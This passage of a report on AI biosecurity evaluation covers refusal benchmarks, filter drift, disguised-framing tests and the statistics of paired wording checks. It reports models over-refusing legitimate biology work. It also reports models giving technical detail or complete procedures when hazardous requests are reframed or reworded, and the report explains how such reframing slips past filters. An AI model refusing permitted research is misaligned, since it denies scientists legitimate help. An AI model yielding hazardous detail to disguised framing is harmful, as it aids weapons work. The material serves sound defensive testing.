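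SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the over-refusal to judgement calls near the boundary between harmless and hazardous. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to that boundary, covering subjects such as epidemiology and the history of weapons programmes. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 prompts in these themes (38%) in at least seven of ten runs. It also refused 10 of the 84 prompts in the other themes (12%), on subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology. Most of the errors are therefore where SecureBio says they are, but a student asking about ordinary biology would still encounter some refusals.

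### The same prompts on different days

On 2 July 2026, SecureBio retested four models it had tested in May, using the same prompts and grading method.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, May | Hazardous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Refusal rates on hazardous questions changed by 12 to 28 points in about seven weeks for three of the four models. Randomness in the models' answers can't explain this, because with 3,980 responses per run it would typically shift the difference between two runs by no more than about one point. In the clearest case, Gemini, none of the refusals in May came from a provider filter and nearly all of them did in July, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter around an unchanged model. The four models' answer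 rates on harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points, so Gemini became much stricter about hazardous questions with almost no effect on legitimate users.

SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October and early November. Most models' results changed little over that period, but Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of hazardous prompts throughout, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in one week. SecureBio traced both changes to the providers' filters.

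In the October figures, Opus 5.5 refused 99% of the hazardous prompts but also 63% of the harmless ones, so the 99% rate means little by itself. A filter that blocks most of pathogen biology will also block most rewordings of a hazardous question, so the rate may well hold for new phrasings. As Anthropic narrows the filter to let more science through, the filter has to make finer distinctions, and wording could start to matter more. A steady 99% on the same 398 prompts can't rule that out, because the phrasings that change the filter's decisions may not be in the set.

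Drift can also distort tests of rewording. An evaluator who sent the original prompts to Gemini in May and the reworded ones in July could have concluded that rewording raises refusals by 28 points, even if it had no effect. Both versions therefore need to be sent at the same time.

### A repair checked with the test that found the fault

Developers also change safeguards before release, sometimes because an outside tester has found a problem. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants with the same checkpoint but different safeguards. Some had the full production safeguards, and one had the provider's biology filters switched off, so any refusal had to come from the model itself.

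One benchmark gives an AI agent a hazardous task related to evading biosecurity controls. With the filters off, the first variant refused 2.1% of the requests, while earlier pre-release models from OpenAI, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused 100%. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk but warns that the help could still transfer to the dangerous version. A judge who looked only at the material in the answer might have missed this risk.

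SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. With the filters off, the updated variant refused every request on the benchmark. In the variants with production safeguards, the filters had blocked every request from the start, so someone testing only the finished product would have seen a 100% refusal rate before and after the repair and missed that the model behind the filters had stopped refusing. This matters because OpenAI can switch the filters off for trusted users, and an attacker may find a way past them.

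The repair was quick and clearly worked on these requests, but this is much weaker evidence of how the model handles others. The same benchmark revealed the fault and confirmed the repair, and all its requests concern one task, so they are about as informative as one template filled in many ways. OpenAI might have restored a general tendency to refuse hazardous biology, or it might have taught the model to recognise this task in roughly this form. Either change would produce a score of 100%, and so would a model that had begun to refuse all work on the subject, including legitimate work.

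To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to compare the first and updated variants on requests that were not used in the repair: new wordings of the same task, other hazardous tasks, and harmless tasks with similar vocabulary. A narrow repair would raise refusals only on the original requests. BioTIER, which SecureBio also ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, could supply some of the new requests if the evaluator tested both variants with their filters off.

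BioTIER could develop the same problem over time. SecureBio offers it to developers for testing before release, and OpenAI's scores seem to be improving. GPT-5.5 refused 52.3% of the hazardous prompts in July, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%. OpenAI's safeguards may have improved in general, or the company may have learned what kind of questions BioTIER contains. Marshall and colleagues held back a set of prompts during development. A much higher refusal rate on the familiar prompts than on the held-back ones would suggest that safeguards had been fitted to the benchmark. However, both sets presumably share the writers' style, so the comparison could miss fitting to that style.

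### One request in twenty wordings

BioTIER's prompts differ in both content and wording, so its results can't show the effect of wording alone. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) separated the two by putting each of 24 expert-written scenarios, drawn from six areas of biomedicine, into four kinds of framing with five variants each, for a total of 480 prompts. Ordinary template sets insert different requests into a fixed sentence, whereas the templates in *BioDisclose* keep the request fixed and vary the framing around it.

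They also graded each response as a refusal, general concepts, technical detail, or a complete procedure, instead of just as a refusal or an answer. The table shows the share of responses at each of these four levels, counting blocks by the provider as refusals.

| System | Refusal | General concepts only | Technical detail, but no complete procedure | Complete procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.6% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
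| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 5.0% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 5.6% | 35.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.1% | 7.7% | 43.4% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 35.0% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% |

The last two columns together give the share of responses with technical detail. Qwen 3.7 Max had the highest share, at 64.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest, at 9.2%. Averaged over the five systems, this share was 25.8% for the kind of framing that drew out the least detail and 43.2% for the kind that drew out the most. Both used the same 24 scenarios, so the difference of about 17 points is a fair estimate of how much framing matters, as long as the variants really asked for the same thing. This effect is substantial, but the difference between the best and worst systems was about three times as large. The framing that drew out the most detail also varied by system, so a developer can't fix the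 problem by learning to recognise one kind.

The absolute numbers warrant caution. An automatic scorer graded the responses for technical detail by looking for features such as quantities, materials and ordered steps, but it did not check whether the details were correct. On 250 responses that people also graded, people agreed with 85% of the scorer's "technically detailed" labels, and the scorer flagged 91% of the responses that people judged detailed. Zhu and colleagues also capped responses at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have cut some procedures short and made complete ones seem rarer than they would be in ordinary use.

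The provider's filter for GPT-5.6 Sol helped, but it blocked only 93 of the 480 prompts. The model responded to the other 387, and about 27% of those responses gave technical detail. Across all 480 prompts, the rate was 21.5%.

None of the 480 prompts in BioDisclose is a direct request. Zhu and colleagues show direct prompting only as an illustration. The 17-point difference is therefore between one disguise and another, and it doesn't show how much refusal drops when a direct request is disguised.

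Comparing BioDisclose with BioTIER doesn't fill the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts but withheld technical detail in response to 78.5% of BioDisclose's. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused less than 30% of BioTIER's and withheld detail in response to 50.8% of BioDisclose's. The rates probably differ because the two sets cover different topics and score answers differently, rather than because safeguards work better against disguised requests than against ordinary questions from biologists. For instance, BioDisclose includes misconduct with laboratory animals and human tissue samples, which BioTIER's themes don't cover.

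### Pairs that change the content instead

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), an older set, also uses pairs of prompts, but for another purpose. Professional red-teamers at Scale AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety, each with a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. Thirty of the 500 concern biology. The red-teamers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, which three models used to grade the responses. A response's risk score is the percentage of questions that a majority of the three models answered with yes.

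Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average risk score of 70.16 out of 100 on the biological prompts and 66.29 on the full set. Knight and colleagues describe biology as particularly challenging for most models, but 30 prompts are too few to confirm that for any single model. If individual prompt scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average of 30 would have a margin of error of about 14 points, much more than the 4-point difference between Gemini's scores. The results are from the first half of 2025 and predate all the models in BioDisclose.

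The red-teamers developed their prompts by probing existing models, about a fifth from each of four large developers and the rest from others. This spread the unfairness across developers, but it still favoured prompts that had already worked on at least one model. Knight and colleagues also acknowledge that their red-teamers lack the specialised knowledge of real malicious actors, so the biological prompts are more informative about skilled manipulation than about how a biologist would ask.

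The harmless counterparts test whether a model can tell a dangerous request from a safe one on a related subject. The two requests in a pair ask for different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of wording.

### No template version of the same questions

None of these three sets includes template versions of its own requests, so none can be used to calculate a transfer gap for biology. Borrowing a template score from another benchmark doesn't work either, because the size and direction of the gap depend on which score is used. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the attempts in RefusalBench's most harmful module and 17% of the benchmark's dual-use prompts, and both groups come from templates. In May, it refused 45.5% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, which were written by biologists. That rate was about 50 points below the first template score and about 28 points above the second.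 By July, after the change to Google's filter, it was about 22 points below the first and about 56 points above the second.

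## What happens when the hazard is not in the wording?

In every biology prompt set so far, the hazard is in the text of the prompt, even when the prompt is naturally written. But biologists also work with AI agents, models that can open files, run software and carry out a task in many steps. An agent may receive an ordinary-sounding request along with a data file that makes the task dangerous. A test that only rewords requests would miss this kind of hazard.

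*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests agents on such requests. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research, and many mention viruses, toxins or disease, so a keyword filter may block them. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional. Their text reads like normal laboratory work, and an agent can find the hazard only by analysing the attached data.

The researchers published one example each of the Routine and Red-Team tasks. The Routine task names a snake toxin and asks for molecules that bind to it, as antivenom researchers might. The Red-Team task asks for help producing a protein and doesn't mention that the protein in the attached file is toxic. A safeguard that relied on alarming words would flag the Routine task and miss the Red-Team one.

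### More refusals of legitimate work than of hidden hazards

The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions). The ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous Red-Team tasks. Claude Opus models had the highest rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused a larger share of Routine tasks than of Red-Team tasks, and the gap widened as the required laboratory containment level rose from 1 to 3 on the standard four-level scale.

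Provider filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. When a filter blocks a task, the result doesn't show what the model would have done.

Two counting rules may have lowered the rates. About 10% of the 5,136 runs produced nothing to score, and the researchers counted these as not blocked. They identified provider blocks by a characteristic message or code, which they list for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic but not for Google. They may therefore have missed blocks by Google's filter, which caused nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals when SecureBio tested it in July.

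The high refusal rates on legitimate work also reflect the choice of tasks. SecureBio found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question in BioTIER, and it calls over-refusal a minority problem. The Routine tasks are deliberately closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful work, and their designers don't claim that an ideal agent would perform them all. But they point out that refusing work adapted from the scientific literature is stricter than the journals' safeguards.

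### Did the text trigger the refusals?

Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates on the two sets correlated at 0.91. The researchers infer that surface text drives both rates. They argue that even the Red-Team tasks, which avoid obviously alarming words, contain technical terms that a filter might recognise.

The correlation is weak evidence for this. Configurations that refuse many tasks in one set also refuse many in the other, but any general difference in caution would produce that pattern. For example, three systems that refused 10%, 40% and 70% of all tasks at random would have a correlation near 1. The configurations also aren't independent. Half of them use Anthropic's models, so a single broad filter at Anthropic could account for much of the correlation.

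Refusal rates on harmless and dual-use prompts can be highly correlated across models even when some models clearly distinguish the two sets. The rates published in *RefusalBench* give a correlation of about 0.79 across 19 models, yet one of those models, Grok 4.20, refused 3% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the dual-use ones.

The refusal rates are better evidence. Nearly all the safeguards refused more Routine tasks than Red-Team ones. If they had mainly responded to the hidden hazards, they would have refused more Red-Team tasks. The researchers also report that the filters acted before the agent could reason about the task, so those blocks can't have depended on the agent's analysis of the data.

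This makes it likely that most refusals were not reactions to the hidden hazard, but it doesn't show what triggered them. The trigger could have been alarming words, the topic or the kind of work. The two sets differ in all of these and in the data attached.

RefusalBench suggests that the kind of work requested affects refusals even when the prompt contains no alarming words. When the target was an ordinary human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10% of prompts about predicting protein structure and 84% of prompts about designing enzymes. In a smaller test on 36 prompts, the researchers changed only the system prompt. Refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points for three models from other companies, but by no more than 7 points for two Claude models from Anthropic, the company with the strictest results in BioSecBench-Refusal.

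A direct test would keep the wording of each task the same but attach a file for a hazardous protein in half the runs and a harmless one in the rest. A safeguard that responds only to the request's text would refuse both versions equally often. Keeping the file and rewording the request would show how much the wording affects refusals.

### Missed hazards and weak analysis

An agent that helps with a Red-Team task may not have understood the data. Suppose one agent recognises the hazard in a quarter of the files and refuses all of those tasks. Another recognises every hazard but refuses only a quarter of the tasks. Both have a refusal rate of 25%, but the first needs to get better at biology and the second needs better safeguards.

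The difference matters less to an attacker, who gets help either way. The amount of help is unclear because the benchmark counts any attempt to answer as acceptance, even if the answer would not work.

There is evidence that agents often misread biological data. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) tested 22 agent configurations on 111 questions about the function of proteins, viruses and other biological material. When agents attempted an answer, they were right about 24% of the time on questions that relied on a sequence or structure, compared with 43% on those that provided laboratory measurements. Only 24 questions relied on sequences or structures. Agents are probably more accurate in general, because the team favoured tasks that agents had failed before. Still, weak analysis could explain many of the missed hazards.

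If it does, more capable models should miss fewer of them, and a later test gives some support for this. LatchBio, one of the two companies that created BioSecBench-Refusal, ran it on xAI's Grok 4.6. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the model refused 59.2% of the Red-Team tasks and completed 64.8% of the Routine ones. No other model tested scored above 50% on both measures.

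LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model rather than a filter. The model often refused after detecting a conflict between the attached data and the stated purpose, so the wording of a request can't explain all refusals, at least in this system. But Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about 41% of the requests with hidden hazards.

Skill at analysing data probably isn't the whole explanation. Grok 4.6 scored at most 44% on *BioSecBench-Function*, while Claude Opus 5 scored 50%. LatchBio also reports that the latest version of Grok 4.6 did much better on the refusal benchmark than the earlier versions it tested, but neither LatchBio nor xAI explains what changed. If xAI used the earlier results to improve the model, some of the gain may be specific to these tasks.

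### Asking an agent to judge the task

In a variant of BioSecBench-Refusal, the researchers told agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them only to accept or refuse it, not to carry it out. To get credit for refusing a Red-Team task, an agent also had to name at least one of the risks a human reviewer had identified.

GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks in this variant, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that reasoning helps, but warn that provider filters left few decisions to study. Each configuration made at most 138 attempts at these tasks (46 tasks, three times each), so the largest gain is about nine more refusals, which could come from three tasks refused in all three runs.

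The agents may also have become more suspicious without getting better at telling hazardous tasks from legitimate ones. In one harness, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the legitimate Routine tasks when asked to judge them, compared with the 4% reported when it was asked to do them. That is a rise of 16 points, while its correct refusals of hazardous tasks rose by less than 7. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because a refusal had to give the right reason to count only when the task was hazardous. But agents warned that something may be wrong are naturally more likely to refuse tasks of every kind.

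### The companies behind the benchmark

The researchers work mainly for LatchBio and American Wetware, which both have an interest in how AI models handle biology. In *Scaling AI in Biology Responsibly*, LatchBio offers AI developers benchmarks, safety audits, red-teaming and checks on customers' legitimacy, so it could profit if safeguards look inadequate.

The researchers also want agents that do more biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that current refusals disrupt legitimate work. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's creators, who calls his daily experience with frontier AI "one of frustration".

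These interests don't make the results wrong, and the benchmark reports both missed hazards and over-refusal. But the choice of Routine tasks largely determines how overcautious a safeguard looks, and outsiders can inspect only the two published examples.

### What real requests look like

The Red-Team tasks show how specialists imagine disguised requests. Evidence about real requests is scarce, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

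| Research | Help requested | What Anthropic's biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A grant application | Blocked the requests |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work off the stronger models |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | A complete grant application | Allowed it |
| Venom toxins as a basis for medicines | A database and design software | Allowed nearly all of it |
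| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Design work and progress reports | Allowed nearly all of it |

Nobody in these cases stated a plan to hurt people. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that users don't state such aims in "a comic book kind of way". Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. The scientists may have hidden a harmful intent, their institutions may have hidden it from them, or there may have been none.

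Anthropic was concerned mostly by the context. The first grant application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The bird flu researcher had a credible institutional background but concealed their location and used an anonymous email address. The poxvirus request came through a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The venom project had an explicit medical goal, but it was part of a state-supported programme in a place where international assessments had raised concerns about work on such toxins. Anthropic describes a suspicious instruction only in the fifth case, where the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

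These requests have little in common with one-sentence template prompts. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and much of the help was ordinary professional work like editing and data analysis. The tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are more realistic in this respect, but a careful agent can find the hazard in a Red-Team task by examining the file. In Anthropic's cases, some of the evidence came from account records and other sources that a model would not see in the conversation.

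The first case also shows how the description of research might matter. The filter blocked the original grant application, but Claude later helped edit documents from the same research that described the changes to the virus in less alarming terms. This isn't a clean test of wording, because the task had also changed from drafting a proposal to editing documents, and the research had moved on. It is still the closest these cases come to comparing two descriptions of one real project.

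The other results depended on what Anthropic had chosen to block. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with lighter safeguards that had each refused fewer than half of BioTIER's hazardous questions. The poxvirus application passed because it focused on weakening the virus. The filter let the toxin projects through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Testing the filter with new wordings would not reveal this limit, because it is not meant to stop such requests.

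A broader filter can block such work without detecting anyone's intent. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model. Diverting these topics would probably cover most of the requests in the five cases, whatever their wording, but it also makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

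### What the known cases can't reveal

David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. This goes further than Anthropic's own conclusion about the biology cases. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, more cautiously call those cases potential instances of support for weapons development. Both accounts rely on Anthropic, which withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't easily check the cases.

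The five cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic chose them from the most notable and novel activity it had found, and says they aren't typical. Blunt requests that a filter blocked at once would probably not have qualified, so their absence from the sample doesn't show that they are rare. Template prompts could still resemble what some novices type.

The way Anthropic finds misuse also affects the sample. All five cases involved people getting around its regional restrictions, which gave investigators something to look for besides the biology. Someone in a permitted country who asked a few careful questions from an ordinary account would not leave that trace. Anthropic also has agreements not to retain some customers' conversations, and users of the platform in the first case continued to reach Claude through those customers' services after the bans.

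Even a large number of detected cases could misrepresent the groups that misuse a model. Suppose 10 careless groups and 90 careful ones misuse a model, and the provider detects half of the careless groups and 1% of the careful ones. The provider will find about five careless groups and one careful one, so most known cases will involve careless groups even though 90% of the groups are careful.

Anthropic also searched more systematically, reviewing 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. The search covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, so it gives no estimate for lone novices, private groups or anyone whose affiliation stayed hidden.

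## How is a check with new wordings designed and analysed?

To measure the wording gap for a biology safeguard, an evaluator needs the same requests in both template and natural wording. None of the sets described so far includes such pairs. The statistics are fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in the decisions the evaluator makes before sending any prompts.

### Naming the target and freezing the system

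The evaluator first describes the target distribution in enough detail that a critic could disagree with it. "Realistic biology requests" is too vague. With a description such as "single questions in English from people with a biology degree who give no reason for asking", the writers know what to produce, and readers can see that the result won't cover long conversations or attached data files.

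Next, the evaluator freezes the model version, the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, and the sampling and reasoning settings. The reasoning setting can affect results a great deal. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take more resources or access than a task needed. Compared with the same model fine-tuned only on good advice, it gave the acceptable answer about 1 percentage point less often with reasoning on and 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. An evaluator who sent the templates in one mode and the new wordings in the other could mistake an effect of the reasoning setting for an effect of wording.

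A developer who adjusts a filter's threshold after seeing the new wordings can close the gap on those wordings without learning whether the filter works on others. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) avoided this by choosing thresholds on one set of questions, then fixing them, along with the prompts and decision rules, before testing on another set. An outside service timestamped these choices, so readers can check that they were made before the test.

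Outside evaluators can't freeze a system that a provider runs, but they can send the two versions of each request close together and in random order, so that a change like the one to Gemini's filter affects both about equally. It also helps to include a control, such as the unmodified model that Kaplan ran in every session. That model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

### Obtaining new wordings and checking them

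The people who write the new wordings should not have built the safeguard or seen the templates. They should work from a neutral description of each request's content, because writers who start from the template tend to keep its vocabulary and sentence structure. A language model can write the new versions, but then they all come from one source. Kaplan had Llama 3.3 write six paraphrases of each question from a checklist. People or other reviewers could check each paraphrase before use. One of the two models Kaplan tested was the closely related Llama 3.1, so the source of the paraphrases was less independent than it could have been.

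Experts who have not seen any responses then compare the two versions of each request and discard pairs that ask for different things. They must do this before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to find fault with pairs that gave an unwelcome result.

The evaluator should also measure how far the new wordings are from the templates. One simple measure is how much text two prompts share. Mahato compared 208 new prompts with 916 from earlier tests and found no exact matches. The highest similarity was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Mahato warns that this doesn't show that the prompts differ in topic or meaning, but that matters less in a wording test, where both should stay the same. The cosine similarity that Golchin and Wetter used to find near-copies is harder to interpret here, since a low value could mean that either the wording or the request has changed. Comparing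 the new wordings with each other is also useful, because they may share a pattern of their own.

### Crossing content with form

In a crossed design, evaluators write the same content in every form. If an evaluator sent 40 requests as templates and 40 different requests in natural wording, a difference in refusals could come from either the wording or the content. Only an evaluator with authorised access to dangerous content can use a crossed design for real requests as well as surrogate ones. Each writer should also cover every subject. If one person words all the questions about viruses and another all those about toxins, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in refusals comes from the writer's style or the subject.

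Each hazardous request also needs a harmless partner on the same subject that shares much of its vocabulary and is written in the same two forms. If refusals fall by 20 percentage points on both the hazardous and the harmless requests, the new wording has made the safeguard less likely to refuse requests in general, but no worse at telling the two kinds apart.

### Recording which component refused

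The evaluator should log whether the provider's filter, the model or a later safeguard stopped each request. Mahato's study shows how misleading the final refusal rate can be without such a log. It sent biology prompts to commercial models and passed each draft answer to an added safeguard, which could allow it, add a warning, remove parts or refuse. Requests that the provider had already refused never reached the added safeguard. For a single request,

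I = P + (1 − P) × D

where I is 1 if anything intervened, P is 1 if the provider refused, and D is 1 if the added safeguard intervened. Averaging I over hazardous requests and subtracting its average over harmless ones gives Youden's index, and the formula splits the index into the provider's contribution and the added safeguard's.

A test of two added safeguards with Claude Opus 4.5, using 47 matched groups of RefusalBench prompts, couldn't show whether either safeguard would catch a dual-use prompt, because the provider refused all 47 dual-use prompts before they reached either safeguard. The provider also refused 21 of the harmless prompts, which gives an index of 55 points without any added safeguard. With either safeguard added, the system stopped all the dual-use prompts and about half of the harmless ones. One safeguard left the index at 55. The other, a Gemini model acting as moderator,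 lowered it to 51 because Mahato counted its malformed replies as wrongly blocking harmless prompts.

Mahato then tested both setups, unchanged, on 104 new pairs of prompts from a public biology set. Each pair had one prompt labelled for refusal and one labelled harmless. A rule set in advance required the upper confidence bound on the share of harmless prompts stopped to be no more than 20%.

| Setup | Prompts labelled for refusal that were stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Upper bound for harmless prompts |
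|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 92 of 104 | 31 of 104 (29.8%) | – |
| Provider and Gemini moderator | 92 of 104 | 42 of 104 (40.4%) | 51.8% |
| Provider and word-based rules | 95 of 104 | 31 of 104 (29.8%) | 40.9% |

Neither setup met the 20% limit on harmless prompts stopped. The provider alone had refused nearly 30% of them, so no threshold for the added safeguard could have brought the total below 20%. Both setups stopped far more hazardous prompts than harmless ones, and without a preset limit, that might have been the only result reported. The outcome also depended on the choice of harmless prompts, since the same two setups had met the limit on ordinary laboratory questions, stopping only 3.7% and 0% of them.

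The study has weaknesses that a wording test should avoid. A model expanded 30 handwritten seed prompts into the public set, but the set's records don't show which pairs came from which seed. Mahato therefore couldn't group related pairs, so the confidence bounds are probably too narrow. An evaluator can prevent this by recording from the start which prompt each wording came from. Mahato also used the set's labels without expert review, and this test didn't compare different wordings of one request. An earlier part of the study did, and found that three fixed changes to the prompts altered between 1.5% and 12.3% of decisions, depending on the added safeguard. Those figures don't give a wording gap because they don't show whether refusals rose or fell.

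### Repeating runs and fixing the acceptable gap

A model's results vary from run to run. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, comes with a warning that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Sending each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), two answers per question reduce the variance of a score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

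Repeats help less when a safeguard's decisions are stable. Mahato sent a subset of prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 three times, and the provider's refusals never changed, although the visible text of the drafts differed for 58% of these prompts. Repeats are still useful for a null test, in which the evaluator compares the templates with themselves. Kaplan compared two samples from each of 40 configurations on one set of questions, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two configurations, as expected by chance. If identical prompts show a gap more often than chance predicts, the evaluator should look for a fault in the procedure before attributing gaps to the wording.

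The last decision before testing is how large a gap is acceptable. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference for "no effect" but acknowledges not fixing it before measuring, which makes it less convincing as a standard. A statistically insignificant result is not enough to show that wording makes little difference, since a small enough test will rarely find anything significant. The usual requirement is that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the limit.

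Showing that the gap between wordings is small can take many requests. Suppose wording changes the outcome for one content in ten, equally often in each direction, so that the average difference is zero. An 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 10 percentage points would then require about 86 contents, and showing that it is below 5 points would require about 340.

### An invented example

An evaluator writes 40 hazardous requests, each as a template and in a new wording, and sets the acceptable gap in refusal rates at 10 percentage points. The system refuses 38 of the templates and 30 of the new wordings.

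| | New wording refused | New wording not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template refused | 29 | 9 | 38 |
| Template not refused | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The gap is 38 − 30 = 8 requests out of 40, or 20 points. Only the ten contents with different outcomes contribute to it: nine that the system refused only as templates and one that it refused only in the new wording. If b is 9, c is 1 and n is 40, the standard error of the gap is

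√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(10 − 1.6) / 40 ≈ 0.072

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 6 to 34 points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a lopsided split could be due to chance. If wording made no difference, each of the ten changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of one or fewer heads in ten tosses is 11/1024, and doubling it to allow for a split in the other direction gives an exact p of about 0.02. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found the exact test too conservative and recommends a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here the mid-p value is about 0.012.

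The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the new wordings lower refusals, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The 90% interval runs from 8 to 32 points, which includes the 10-point limit, so the test hasn't shown either that the system's gap is acceptable or that it exceeds the limit.

A test of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. This follows from Kaplan's rule that the smallest effect a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about four times as many contents, or 160. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

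The log of refusals would help explain the gap. Suppose the provider's filter blocked 34 of 40 templates and 18 of 40 new wordings, and the model refused 4 of the remaining templates and 12 of the remaining new wordings. The filter's rate fell from 85% to 45%, and the model refused some of the additional requests that got through. The developer should look at the filter first. To find out how the new wordings affect the model, the evaluator would have to switch the filter off, because the model received only 6 of the templates but 22 of the new wordings.

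If the system also refused 6 of the 40 harmless partners when they were written as templates and 4 when they were reworded, Youden's index fell from 80 to 65 points. Part of the 20-point drop in refusals of hazardous requests came from the system refusing less often overall, but it also became worse at separating hazardous requests from harmless ones.

### Why use pairs?

Pairing means that the two refusal rates concern the same contents, so an unlucky draw of harder requests for one form can't create the gap. It can also make the estimate more precise. As Miller explains, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps when the same contents tend to get the same outcome in both forms. If the two forms have equal variances and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller's worked example says a third,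 but the formula in the paper gives a half.)

In the invented example, pairing narrows the margin only from 15 points to 14. The system refused nearly all the templates, which leaves little variation for the two forms to share, so their correlation is only about 0.13. Pairing helps more when a safeguard refuses some contents and answers others regardless of wording. If a system refused 24 of 40 templates and 20 of 40 new wordings, with 19 contents refused in both forms, the margin would be about 12 points with pairing and 22 without it.

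### Several wordings of one content

A single new wording may be unusually easy or hard to refuse, so a good test has several for each content. Results for wordings of the same content are related, so five wordings of each of 40 contents provide less information than 200 independent results, just as many fillings of one template have a small effective sample size. Miller found that accounting for related questions can make standard errors over three times as large.

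The remedy is to calculate one difference per content. The template scores 1 if the system refused it and 0 if it did not, and the difference is this score minus the share of new wordings that the system refused. If the system refused the template and three of five new wordings, the difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The average of these differences is the gap, and their spread across the 40 contents gives its standard error.

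There is also a version of McNemar's test for such data. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* applied it to people's answers and those of their relatives, where each pair of people answered several questions. In the notation used here, the test statistic is

χ² = (Σ d)² / Σ d²

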